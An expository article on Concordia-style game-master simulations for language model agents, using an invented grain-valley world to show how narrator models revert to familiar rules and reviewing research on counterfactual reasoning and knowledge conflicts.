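# Game-master simulations of counterfactual worlds for language model agents

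## Game masters, language model agents and invented worlds

In a game-master simulation, language models play the characters, and another language model, called the game master or narrator, decides the outcomes of their actions. For example, a character might say that she is carrying a sack of grain to the barn. The game master then writes what happened (she reached the barn, the door stuck, a neighbour saw her) and tells each character what that character would have noticed. Researchers use these simulations to study how groups of artificial agents trade, argue, vote and make rules for themselves. They can also place the agents in a counterfactual world, which is a simulated world whose physical or social rules differ from those of the human world. However, the game master learned from human writing, so its narration may not follow the rules of an invented world.

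### Language models and their priors

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes an answer by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. As *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) explains, such a model learns patterns, facts and some reasoning ability from its training text, and it can also store passages and reproduce them word for word.

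A model's prior is what it treats as likely because of that training, before it reads anything about the situation. Given the words "she let go of the cup and it", most models will predict that the cup falls. A description of an unusual world can shift the prediction, but it competes with what the training text made probable.

Agents have priors about how a story is told as well as about its facts. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) isolates these "narrative priors" with three games that share one decision structure. The agent investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a problem in a company's computer systems, or a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. The options are equivalent in all three, so a consistent difference in behaviour between the games suggests that the story caused it. Much smaller changes can matter too. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against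 human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve models through a set of classic social experiments and found that swapping the order of two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

### From coded worlds to narrated ones

Agent-based models are much older than language models. In an agent-based model, a program simulates many individuals, each following its own rule, and the researcher watches what the group does. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, is a standard example. Two kinds of agent occupy the squares of a grid, and each agent moves elsewhere if too few of its neighbours in the eight surrounding squares are of its own kind. Even when agents only mildly prefer their own kind, the grid can end up highly segregated. The programmer wrote every rule of that world, including what counts as a neighbour and what a move does, and program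 code computes the outcomes.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, kept the coded world but used a language model to control the agents. They put 25 agents in a small simulated town, Smallville, and gave each a one-paragraph description of its occupation and relationships. The model planned the agents' days and wrote their conversations, drawing on a stored record of what each had experienced. The researchers gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. The agents spread the invitation, and five came to the café on the day.

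The town itself was fairly conventional game software. The researchers drew the map and the collision map themselves, ordinary path-finding code moved the characters, and a server recorded each character's location and each object's state. The exception was that when a character used an object, the program asked a language model what happened to the object and recorded the answer (the coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee"). An outcome that a language model writes is a narrated outcome. In Smallville, which was meant to resemble an ordinary town, the model's prior about coffee machines helped.

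Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in December 2023, extended narration to the whole environment. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) use the term "generative agent-based model" for a simulation in which language models produce both the agents' behaviour and the world's responses. An agent describes in plain English what it is attempting, and the game master determines the result. The designer can still use program code to simulate any part of the world.

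Game masters are attractive largely because they save labour. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* that, in older models, researchers often had to treat people as simple reward maximisers and reduce their surroundings to a few variables. A game master handles the open-ended details, so the designer need only code the mechanics that matter to the research question. The designer can let the game master write whatever its language model generates, hold it to hard-coded limits, or choose something in between.

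The term "game master" and the role it describes come from tabletop role-playing games. In 1969 David Wesely refereed a Napoleonic wargame set in the fictional German town of Braunstein, and he gave some players civilian parts such as mayor, banker and university chancellor. The players began talking to one another in character and travelling around the town, which he had not planned for. When two of them wanted to fight a duel, he had to improvise rules for it. Dave Arneson developed this kind of game and, with Gary Gygax, created *Dungeons & Dragons*. The game master applies the written rules, invents what the rules leave out, and plays every character the players don't control.

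Concordia gives all of the game master's work to a language model. In a simulated physical world, Vezhnevets and colleagues write, that work includes checking whether an agent's action is physically plausible. This check makes sense in a simulation of a small-town election, but plausibility by human standards is the wrong test in a world with different physics. When a human game master forgets a house rule, the players will probably object. In Concordia the players are also language models, often with much the same training as the game master, and they may accept the familiar outcome too.

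### Why researchers want counterfactual worlds

Simulations are commonly used to explore what would happen under other conditions. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions historical and future counterfactuals and the piloting of large policy changes. These alternatives are mostly close to the human world. The case for simulating worlds much less like it is based on a problem of evidence.

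*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in a world inspired by the political theory of Thomas Hobbes. The agents started in anarchy and self-interest, formed social contracts, delegated enforcement to an authority and reached a stable and prosperous order. The survey interprets this as demonstrating that agents can establish institutions spontaneously. But Hobbes's argument also runs from anarchy through a contract to a sovereign, and the training text of any large model almost certainly contains that argument and much commentary on it. The record of the experiment would look the same whether the agents worked out what their situation required or followed the sequence in Hobbes's argument.

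Researchers have debated this in most detail over the naming game. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose a name from a list and are rewarded when they match. The whole population tends to settle on one name, although each agent sees only its own encounters. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) asked a model about the game's instructions, and it identified a coordination game and predicted convergence. They argued that what looks like an emerging convention could be a reproduction of the training data, and that one remedy would be to invent a completely novel game.

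In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their original experiment. When they questioned the models, every answer assumed that the game had two players. The model's stated strategy was to keep repeating whatever first succeeded, but if a whole population followed it rigidly, different pairs would get stuck on different names. Small committed minorities also overturned settled conventions, which is hard to reconcile with a memorised script that ends in convergence. Even if a model recognises a game, it may still respond to the prompt as written. They conceded, however, that in informal trials with a different game, the ultimatum game, most models said they based their choices on the existing literature.

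Bin Tareaf has since found evidence that partly supports each side. In his version of the naming game, agents agreed quickly because they shared a prior over the listed names. When he gave each agent the names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of the eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. The shared prior therefore explained much of the original agreement, and something closer to negotiation appeared once he disrupted it.

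Researchers can reduce the influence of memorised results by disguising a familiar game. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that many researchers consider an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma valid if a different story justifies the same incentives. But the memorised answer still earns a good payoff in a disguised game, so an agent that copies it and an agent that reasons still behave alike. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the payoffs. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing. He gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the responder gained more by refusing any offer below 40.

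One of the twelve models set its threshold where the payment required. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never acquired one. These were open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and the one that succeeded was the only one trained for reasoning. The strongest current systems may not fail in the same ways, but the same method can be applied to them.

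A payoff table can show whether an agent turns down 37 points, but not whether agents would found a market, a court or a religion, because these can't be reduced to two options on a list. The agents must be free to attempt things the designer did not foresee, and a game master makes this possible by deciding what happens when they do. The researcher can describe a world in which a familiar institution does harm and see what the agents build. If they build the familiar institution anyway, they are probably repeating a human template. If they build something that suits the world, adaptation is the better explanation, although the wording of the rules may have hinted at the answer.

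### The grain valley

An example will make this concrete. It is an illustration invented here, and no one has published an experiment on it. In a certain valley, two rules differ from those of the human world:

- Unsupported objects rise instead of falling.
- Grain kept under a roof halves each night, while grain left on open ground grows by a tenth.

Grain on the ground counts as supported and stays where it is. Granaries and private stores therefore destroy the grain they are meant to protect. A villager who locks her harvest in a shed will lose some of it by morning and have less than a neighbour who left his in the field.

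Let *G* stand for the observation that the agents keep building granaries. How strongly *G* favours copying over adaptation depends on a ratio of two probabilities:

$$
\frac{P(G \mid \text{agents repeat a human template})}{P(G \mid \text{agents adapt to their world})}
$$

In ordinary farming country, both kinds of agent will probably build granaries, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one and seeing granaries barely helps the researcher distinguish them. In the valley, agents that repeat the template will still build granaries, while agents that respond to their losses will stop. The ratio is now large, so seeing granaries helps the researcher tell which kind of agent built them.

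Suppose, however, that the narrator writes that the grain in the shed was dry and safe at dawn. This is a reversion, a narrated outcome that follows a familiar rule of the human world where a different stated rule applies. A stated rule is one that the designer has written down in text or code. Because granaries now appear to work, agents that adapt to what they observe will build them as well, and the ratio will fall back towards one. A researcher who believes that the valley's rules were in force will conclude that these agents copied a human habit, when they may only have responded sensibly to false reports. Agents that really are copying also benefit from the error, because they can eat grain that should have rotted.

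The narrator's effect on a simulation is easy to overlook because the narrator looks like part of the equipment. *Artificial Institutions* (2026), a study of simulated markets, argues that the results of such simulations come from agents embedded in institutions, not from agents alone, and that researchers should report and stress-test the rules of interaction. A narrator that decides whether a granary works belongs among those rules. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adds that observing a collective pattern does not identify the rule that produced it; researchers have to intervene and measure the effect. Vezhnevets and colleagues regard comparison with the behaviour of real people as the best evidence for a simulation, but no human data exist for the invented valley. The narrator's outcomes can therefore be judged only against the rules as the designer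 wrote them.

Those rules settle only some cases. If a villager lets go of a jar and the narrator has it smash on the floor, the narrator has misapplied a stated rule. Anyone can spot such errors by comparing the narration with the rule, and can count how often they occur.

The narrator often has to fill in details that no rule covers. For example, the designer has not said whether a cloth stretched over poles is a roof, or whether birds eat grain left in the open. If the narrator writes that birds strip the field every morning, leaving grain outside becomes as ruinous as it would be on a human farm. A check for broken rules would still pass this narration, because it contradicts nothing in the description of the valley.

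The narrator may also supply other people's reactions. When a villager leaves her harvest in the field, the narrator may have passers-by call her careless, a thief come in the night, and an elder propose a locked store with a guard. If these people are not agents in the experiment, their opinions come from the narrator's prior about how villagers talk. The agents may well adopt the elder's proposal, and a researcher who records the guarded store as their invention would be crediting them with the narrator's idea.

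## How Concordia turns an attempted action into an outcome

When a Concordia agent attempts something, the game master generates an event statement, which records what happened. If the attempt is "Alex makes breakfast", the event statement might be "Alex burned the toast and ate an apple". The event statement is then added to the game master's memory and informs later outcomes.

In their 2023 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues list four questions that the game master has to answer repeatedly:

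1. What is the state of the world?
2. Given that state, what event results from what the players are doing?
3. What do the players observe of the event?
4. What effect does the event have on the grounded variables?

A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money, that the simulation records and checks explicitly. In a simulated economy, for example, the game master can track how much money each agent has, refuse a payment that an agent can't afford, and tell that agent the action was invalid. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider this the game master's most important responsibility. The designer chooses the variables for each experiment (votes for an election, perhaps the stock of lobsters for a fishery), and everything else in the simulated world exists only as text.

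### Memory, components and context

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long simulation soon produces more than that. Concordia therefore keeps the history in a searchable memory and gives the model a short selection for each decision. The text the model receives for one decision is called its context.

Components put the context together. Each is a module whose current state is a statement in ordinary language, such as "Alice is at the pub". Many components update themselves by searching the memory and using a language model to summarise what they find. Others run ordinary code. A hunger component, for instance, can check how many calories an agent has eaten and how recently. An agent's components describe its character, plans and circumstances, while the game master's describe where everyone is, what they own and what has happened.

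Three formulas from the 2023 paper describe the game master's part of a turn. In each of them, *p* is the language model and *t* numbers the steps of the simulation. The sign ~ means that the text on the left is a random draw from the texts the model might produce, and everything after the vertical bar is what the model has in front of it when it produces them. The event statement comes from

$$
e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)
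$$

where:

- *e<sub>t</sub>* is the event statement;
- *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action that the agent attempted;
- **z**<sub>t</sub> is the collection of all the game master's component states;
- *f<sup>e</sup>* is a formatting function, which turns those states into a prompt, in the simplest case by joining them end to end.

The model takes a description of the world and an attempted action as input, and generates a description of what happens next. Because the output is sampled randomly, the same attempt in the same situation can turn out differently in another run.

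The game master adds the event statement to its memory and then updates its components:

$$
z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))
$$

Here *z<sup>i</sup>* is the state of component *i*, **m**<sub>t</sub> is the memory, and *f<sup>i</sup>* builds that component's query from the memory and the current states. A component that runs on code replaces the random draw with a calculation.

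Finally, the game master tells the players what they notice. With *j* standing for a player,

$$
o^j_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))
$$

where *o<sup>j</sup>* is that player's observation and *f<sup>o</sup>* formats the updated component states into a request for it. If the game master judges that a player did not notice the event, it sends that player nothing. The event statement does not appear in this last formula. It affects what players see only through the components that have updated since, so an accurate event statement can still lead to an inaccurate observation.

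Agents choose their actions by the same kind of sampling, using their own components. In the basic design, the same model *p* produces the action, the outcome and the report of the outcome, so its prior influences all three.

### One evening in the grain valley

Suppose a villager, Ilse, has 40 kilograms of grain on open ground at dusk. The designer has written the valley's rules into the description of the world. One of the game master's components reports where people are, another summarises relevant past events, and another tracks each villager's grain. The turn runs from dusk to dawn, and Ilse attempts to carry her grain into the shed and lock the door. Under the valley's rules, she should find 20 kilograms in the morning, while a neighbour who leaves 40 kilograms in the field should find 44.

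The table lists the steps of one turn in the order that Vezhnevets and colleagues give. It covers the case where the designer uses a language model wherever Concordia permits one. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Step | Language model call? | Familiar assumption that could enter |
|---|---|---|
| The game master updates its components | Yes, for each component that summarises | "Ilse's harvest is still exposed", which treats open ground as a danger |
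| It passes Ilse her share of the description | Usually not | Nothing new, but Ilse now reads the word "exposed" |
| Ilse updates her own components and states her attempt | Yes, several | Harvests belong in sheds |
| The game master's components register the attempt | Possibly | "The grain is being put somewhere safe" |
| The game master joins the component states into one context | No | Nothing new, but a rule missing here can't affect the event |
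| It writes the event statement | Yes, often several | "The grain stayed dry and safe until dawn" |
| Its components update after the event, including the grain count | Yes, unless code does the counting | 40 kilograms, because the event mentions no loss |
| It decides who noticed what and tells them | Yes | A neighbour sees "a sensible farmer locking up for the night" |
| It checks whether the episode should end | Possibly | The harvest is in, so the story looks finished |

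The experiment is meant to study Ilse's own assumption, in the third row. The assumptions in the other rows come from the apparatus, and Ilse would receive most of them as facts about her world.

The call that writes the event statement is the obvious place for a reversion. Concordia often splits this call into a chain of thought, a series of intermediate questions whose answers help shape the final text. An early answer such as "yes, she stores the grain successfully" may make a loss at dawn seem inconsistent with what the model has already written.

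The game master's later calls can also mislead the villagers. Suppose it correctly writes that half the grain had gone by dawn, but then, when telling the neighbour what he noticed, it might report footprints near the shed. The amount of grain agrees with the valley's rule, but the footprints suggest a thief. Ilse will reasonably buy a stronger lock, which does nothing about the roof.

### How a written rule can fail to reach the model

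A rule that exists only as text affects an outcome only if it reaches the context. This follows from the formula for the event statement, in which the model sees the formatted component states and the attempted action and nothing else. Compare two simulations, one with the halving rule in its world description and one without it. Write **z**<sup>rule</sup> and **z**<sup>none</sup> for the game master's component states in the two cases. If

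$$
f^e(\mathbf{z}^{\text{rule}}_t) = f^e(\mathbf{z}^{\text{none}}_t)
$$

then for the same attempt the two simulations draw their event statements from exactly the same distribution. Ilse's grain is as likely to survive the night in the valley as on an ordinary farm. The designer's document may state the rule very clearly, but at this step it makes no difference.

This can happen in several ways. The rule may be one sentence among hundreds in the game master's memory. A component preparing for Ilse's turn will probably search for memories about Ilse and the shed, and it may miss the sentence "grain kept under a roof halves each night" because that mentions neither. Even if the search finds the rule, a summary may weaken it to "grain keeps poorly indoors", and a narrator working from that summary might describe a little mould instead of halving the grain. Concordia also updates components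 concurrently to save time, and Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee their order. Unless the designer makes the components run in sequence, one may write its summary before another has supplied the information it needs.

The simplest protection is a component whose state never changes, which Concordia permits. Such a component can hold the rules word for word and place them in every context, including those for the calls that update components and write observations, which also need the rules. This ensures that the model reads the rules, but the model may still not follow them. The designer can also have program code calculate the loss, so that applying this particular rule no longer depends on how the model reads it.

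The game master writes an event statement in response to an attempted action, so rules that apply even when no one acts, such as grain under a roof halving every night, need extra care. If Ilse locks 40 kilograms of grain in the shed and visits her sister for three days, no one attempts anything involving the grain while she is away. When she opens the door, the game master has to account for the three nights by halving the amount three times, which leaves 5 kilograms. Alternatively, a component tied to the simulation's clock has to halve the grain each night.

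Concordia records the component states and resulting actions in each run, which helps to locate such failures. For agents, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that a human auditor ask whether an action was reasonable given those states. If it was unreasonable, the fault lies with the model. If it was reasonable but unwanted, the auditor should examine the components. The same reasoning applies to a narrator. If Ilse's grain survives although the halving rule was in the context, the model misapplied the rule. If the rule was missing, the model's output was reasonable given the context, and a better model might well have produced the same result.

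### Common sense as an intended feature

When the context contains no relevant rule, the model fills the gap from its prior. Designers want this when they use Concordia for its usual task of modelling human society. Vezhnevets and colleagues present common sense as one of the main things language models add to agent-based modelling. They plan to compare different models, and they count acting "reasonably" and applying common sense among the qualities that would make a model suitable.

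The examples released with Concordia show why the game master needs common sense. In one, residents of a fictional town elect a mayor while one of them spreads disinformation about a candidate. In another, four friends are snowed in at a pub and two of them argue over a crashed car. If the game master lacked common sense, the designer of the pub scene would have to specify that snow blocks roads and that repairs cost money. That would make these simulations much harder to build and probably less realistic.

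The same applies to culture. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect the social understanding that a model learned from human writing, including any biases, to give the simulated people their background knowledge. This helps make a simulation of human society informative, but in the grain valley it brings in the institutions whose appearance the researcher wants to explain.

*A library for generative social simulation*, Google DeepMind's official introduction to Concordia, also includes the plausibility check in its summary of the game master's job, although a prompt's wording depends on the version and the components the designer selects. Copying that summary into a prompt for the valley could lead the model to let a dropped jar fall. A safer prompt would tell the model to check whether an outcome is possible under the listed rules, and would use the word "plausible" only for matters those rules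 don't cover.

In *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara used Concordia to develop artificial players who could stand in for absent humans. They wrote a few sentences of their own instructions for the game master and ran them with Llama 3.1. They told the game master to judge whether actions are valid under the fifth edition *Dungeons & Dragons* rules, to keep the world consistent, and to remember that the game "should be fun for the players". If a player departs dramatically from the group's shared memories, the event statement should try to bring the campaign back on course.

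This instruction is reasonable for a game evening, but two parts of it would cause trouble in the valley. It names the rulebook without reproducing it, so the model has to draw the rules from its training or from whatever else is in its context. That can work for a famous game, but an invented world has no rulebook to recall, so the model can only find something similar. The request to bring the campaign back on course is more damaging. If villagers abandon private storage and devise a strange institution for sharing open fields, a narrator with this instruction might try to correct the behavior the researcher hoped to observe.

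### Version 2

Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of Concordia on 4 July 2025. The main change to game masters was that they became entities, like the agents. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* records this change in a copy of the release notes. Vezhnevets and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that they took this design from video-game engines. An entity is little more than a name and a container for components, which determine what it can do. A designer changes its behaviour by adding, removing or replacing them. An entity may also represent a company or a court.

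An entity can observe and act. When it acts, each of its context components supplies some information, and a single acting component combines this information into one action. The context components can then respond to what the entity did. Every entity has exactly one acting component because Concordia assumes that an actor takes one action per step, although a step may represent a second or a year. The game master's action is typically a piece of narration.

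This arrangement lets a researcher studying counterfactual worlds replace the acting component and leave all the context components unchanged. If the narrator then reverts less often, the difference comes from how it reached its decision, since it received the same information. The researcher could also keep the acting component and add a component that states the rules.

Version 2 also introduced prefabs, which are ready-made collections of components for an agent or a game master. They are meant to separate the work of an engineer, who writes and tests components in Python, from that of a designer, who combines them into a scenario, often without writing code. This saves a great deal of work, but a designer who has never read a prefab's components may not know what instructions they contain. When a designer adds the valley's rules to a prefab, the model receives them along with instructions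 that someone else wrote, probably with human society in mind.

A separate part of the library, the engine, controls the order in which entities observe and act. Concordia offers three types:

- In a **sequential** engine the agents take turns. The order may be fixed, or the game master may choose who goes next.
- In a **simultaneous** engine all the agents act within the same step, as traders do when they submit bids together.
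- In an **asynchronous** engine agents act at any time and independently of one another, as people do on social media.

The choice of engine affects how much the narrator has to decide. If Ilse and her neighbour both reach for the last empty sack in a sequential engine, whoever acts first gets it, and the narrator only has to register that the sack is gone. In a simultaneous engine, the narrator has to resolve the conflict, and unless the designer has supplied a rule, it may favour the person who seems to own the sack or to need it more. Asynchronous operation makes it harder to keep track of time, which matters in a world where grain changes every night. The 2023 version could process players' turns concurrently to save time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that this often led to inconsistencies.

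### Evaluating, telling stories and simulating

Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt Ron Edwards's theory of tabletop role-playing games to describe three reasons for building a scenario. An evaluationist wants to compare AI systems fairly, which requires standard scenarios and clear measures of success. The Concordia Contest, which tested how well agents handled unfamiliar social situations with partly conflicting interests, had this aim. A dramatist wants a good story. A simulationist wants to model how a world works, ideally as what Edwards calls a "little pocket universe without fudging".

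Concordia supports users with any of these three aims, but Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that no single scenario can serve all three equally well. A dramatist's game master may put a satisfying story ahead of consistent procedure, which the researchers acknowledge may undermine the physical consistency a simulationist needs.

A narrator tuned for a good story can break the valley's rule. Suppose Ilse is the sympathetic main character and her neighbour a minor one, and both lock 40 kilograms of grain in identical sheds. Under the rule, each has 20 kilograms at dawn. A storyteller might instead let Ilse's grain survive because her children are hungry, or make it all vanish to create a crisis. Either outcome could make a good scene, but the loss would then depend on who owns the shed and how far the story has progressed, which are not part of the rule.

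An agent in such a world can't learn the rule from experience, even with careful records, because similar actions don't lead to similar results. It may conclude that whether stored grain survives is a matter of luck, or that deserving people keep their grain. If the villagers then establish a temple to protect their harvests, they may be doing so because of how the narrator plotted the story.

An experiment in a counterfactual world is closest to the simulationist aim, since it depends on the same causes having the same effects. Vezhnevets and colleagues mention exploring counterfactuals as a use for such simulations, but their simulationist priorities also include basing the environment's responses on real observations where possible. This is good advice for a model of a fishing village, but it would bring ordinary grain back into the valley, so a designer can't assume that a simulationist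 configuration suits an invented world.

### The United Nations University builder

United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced the public release of a web application for running Concordia simulations without writing code. According to the university's documentation, even standard examples with two to four agents otherwise need 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python. In the builder, the user enters a premise, describes the agents, and picks a game master from a menu.

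Several entries on that menu combine functions that a researcher might want to keep separate. One game master, which the university recommends for immersive worlds, provides both a physical environment and a dramatic arc. Someone setting up the grain valley could easily choose it for the environment and get the dramatic arc as well. The more plainly described options include a generic game master, one that tracks location, and one that introduces predetermined events at chosen steps.

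The builder also lets the user give the game master its own language model and its own temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A researcher could keep the agents the same and compare two game masters. The user can also choose whether a clock moves forward by a fixed amount at each step or a language model manages the passage of time. In the valley, the second option would let the model decide how many nights have passed, and therefore how much grain remains.

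In the 2023 design, a Python component holds each grounded variable, updates it after relevant events and reports it to the game master during the run. The university's documentation describes an additional method, in which a language model reads the log of a finished simulation and extracts each variable's history. This is a convenient way to get a table of results, but the table is only as accurate as the narration. If the narrator wrote that Ilse's grain was safe, the extracted history will probably show 40 kilograms, and that figure will look just like one the program had calculated.

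Concordia's documented log messages refer to putative events and include the question "Would they do it?" and the phrase "The resolved event was". The game master thus appears to draft an event and, in at least some configurations, to ask whether the people in it would really behave that way before it records the result. This check could stop the game master from giving an agent an action she would never take, but the model's answer will also depend on its prior about what people normally do. The builder can record each request to the language model and the reply, so a researcher can read the exact prompts behind a run.

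The builder uses a modified version of the official game master. The results in the university's accompanying paper came from Concordia 2.4.0 with "two small Game Master patches", which the announcement does not describe. The university has published the modified code, and the builder installs it automatically. A researcher who gets different results for the same scenario in the builder and the official release should compare the two game masters before attributing the difference to the agents.

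## When a stated rule conflicts with what the model has learned

Even when every context includes the valley's rules, they conflict with the enormous number of training sentences in which dropped things fall. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the text in the model's context contradicts what training stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. In an inter-context conflict, two parts of that text contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the stored knowledge is inconsistent, and the model answers differently when someone rewords the question.

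All of these can arise in the grain valley. The rule that unsupported objects rise contradicts the model's stored knowledge. If a component has summarised an earlier scene as "the jar fell and broke", the context also contradicts itself, and the narrator may follow either the rule or the summary. The narrator may also treat a jar that Ilse "drops" differently from one that she "lets go of".

Engineers have no simple way to make a model prefer its context over its stored knowledge. Adjusting a single attention head (a small part of a model that passes information between words) is unreliable. Earlier work identified heads that seemed to favour one source or the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* cites later evidence that heads can swap these roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

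### Three ways the rule can fail

Suppose Ilse lets go of a clay jar in her kitchen. Under the valley's rule, it should rise until it meets the ceiling.

If the rule is not in the context, for instance because a memory search missed it, the narrator will probably write that the jar smashed on the floor.

The narrator may also fail to apply the rule, even though it is in the context, and write that the jar smashed. Sometimes this starts halfway through a scene, as when the jar floats to the ceiling and then Ilse kneels to pick up a broken jar from the floor.

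The opposite mistake is to apply the rule too widely. The other jars in the kitchen are on a shelf, which supports them, so they should stay where they are. A narrator that makes this mistake might describe them all rising to the ceiling. It might also describe clay as unbreakable, which the rule doesn't imply.

A researcher who measures only the slip rate will miss this last error. The slip rate is the share of outcomes governed by a stated rule in which the narrator reverts to the familiar one, so it includes jars that smash but not jars that float off a shelf. A designer who repeats the rule in capital letters might therefore lower the slip rate while making more jars float off shelves.

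### Understanding a rule without applying it

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that the models of the time did well and changed one condition in each. For example, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, or judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. A model might ignore a new rule because it misunderstood the rule, so they paired each test with a simpler comprehension check to rule this out. For base 9, the check was to name the next whole number after a given one.

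GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. In one task, it had to write code for a flipped or rotated picture and add a line to show that it understood the instruction. It put the line in the right place but sometimes drew a house in its usual position. Models also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because bases 8 and 16 are more common in their training text. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered addition but didn't close it.

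These results are for models from 2023, some of which fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy when the number base changed. More recent studies use different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with these. On simple reading tasks, the best newer models lose little or no accuracy when the facts are unfamiliar. They have difficulty when an answer requires several steps or when a premise contradicts something they have learned well.

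### Where would the Eiffel Tower stand?

If Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy too. To answer correctly, a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) call these two abilities contextual override and selective retrieval in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* A narrator describing Ilse's jar needs both abilities, because it has to override the knowledge that jars fall while still using the knowledge that ceilings are solid and clay is brittle.

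Their main experiment gave models a premise about causes and then asked a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-4o with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode. They also trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuning) on 160 counterfactual examples with explanations.

| Relation of the premise to stored knowledge | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
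| Repeats it | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds to it | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve his health? | 60% to 75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts it | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain help cacti grow? | Near 50%, slightly higher after fine-tuning |
| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

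Yamin and colleagues identify two recurring failures. In context-ignoring, the model relies on stored facts despite the premise. In context-overfitting, it follows the premise even where the premise should make no difference. In the valley, the first failure would mean ignoring the rule and the second would mean applying it too widely.

The wording of the questions may partly explain why even a reasoning model scored near chance. The prompt includes the assumption that rain makes deserts expand, but not that rain has stopped causing floods, so a careful reader could defend either answer about the cacti. The valley's rule, that objects rise *instead of* falling, is clearer because it includes the familiar rule it replaces. Designers should probably write every such rule this way.

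Fine-tuning helped most when the premise added something new, and much less when it contradicted what GPT-4o had already learned. To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions. The models soon learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise. This shortcut works for the Eiffel Tower question, where the answer is the country in the premise, but fails if the premise moves New York to Canada and the question is still about the Eiffel Tower. The small models never did well on such irrelevant premises, although these made up an equal share of the training examples.

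A control experiment suggested that fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. The same models easily learned to write out their intermediate steps, a task with no conflicting facts, and reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers instead mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on both relevant and irrelevant premises. But few people who build simulations can retrain a large model from scratch, so anyone who fine-tunes a narrator on scenes from the valley should include plenty in which nothing ought to rise, and test it on such scenes afterwards.

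The small models relied too heavily on the premise, while the commercial models mostly did worst when the premise contradicted facts they had learned. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to later training that rewards commercial models for factual accuracy. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

### The same reasoning with unfamiliar names

Invented worlds also contain people, places and quantities that are new to the model. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how this unfamiliarity affects models' performance when the reasoning stays the same. They turned the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects into templates and wrote 12 questions for each. They then filled every template with ten sets of fictitious names, dates and numbers.

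The replacements had to be consistent with each other and plausible. If an article reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the fictitious numbers also had to add up. Dates had to stay in order, and lifespans had to be realistic, so a historical person couldn't live to 800. A Claude model drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. Because each fictitious question has a factual twin with the same structure, lower accuracy on the fictitious questions is more likely to come from unfamiliar content than from greater difficulty.

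All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model tested, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which multiplied its error rate by 1.78. Losses were larger on questions that required an inference and whose answers changed with the replacements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 9.6 points on these, and the weakest model lost 15.7.

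Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers in each article. Accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as more were replaced. They suggest that a half-changed article conflicts with what the model has learned about the subjects that remain familiar. The grain valley also mixes ordinary sheds, jars and neighbours with two strange rules. A world with entirely unfamiliar objects might be easier to narrate consistently, although the experiment changed facts, not laws of nature.

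Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the answer from the original article. Familiarity therefore affected reasoning in some less direct way than copying. If narrators behave similarly, checking only for jars that hit the floor will miss other mistakes, such as a jar that hovers at waist height, which follows neither the valley's rule nor the familiar one.

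### Impossible events and nonsense

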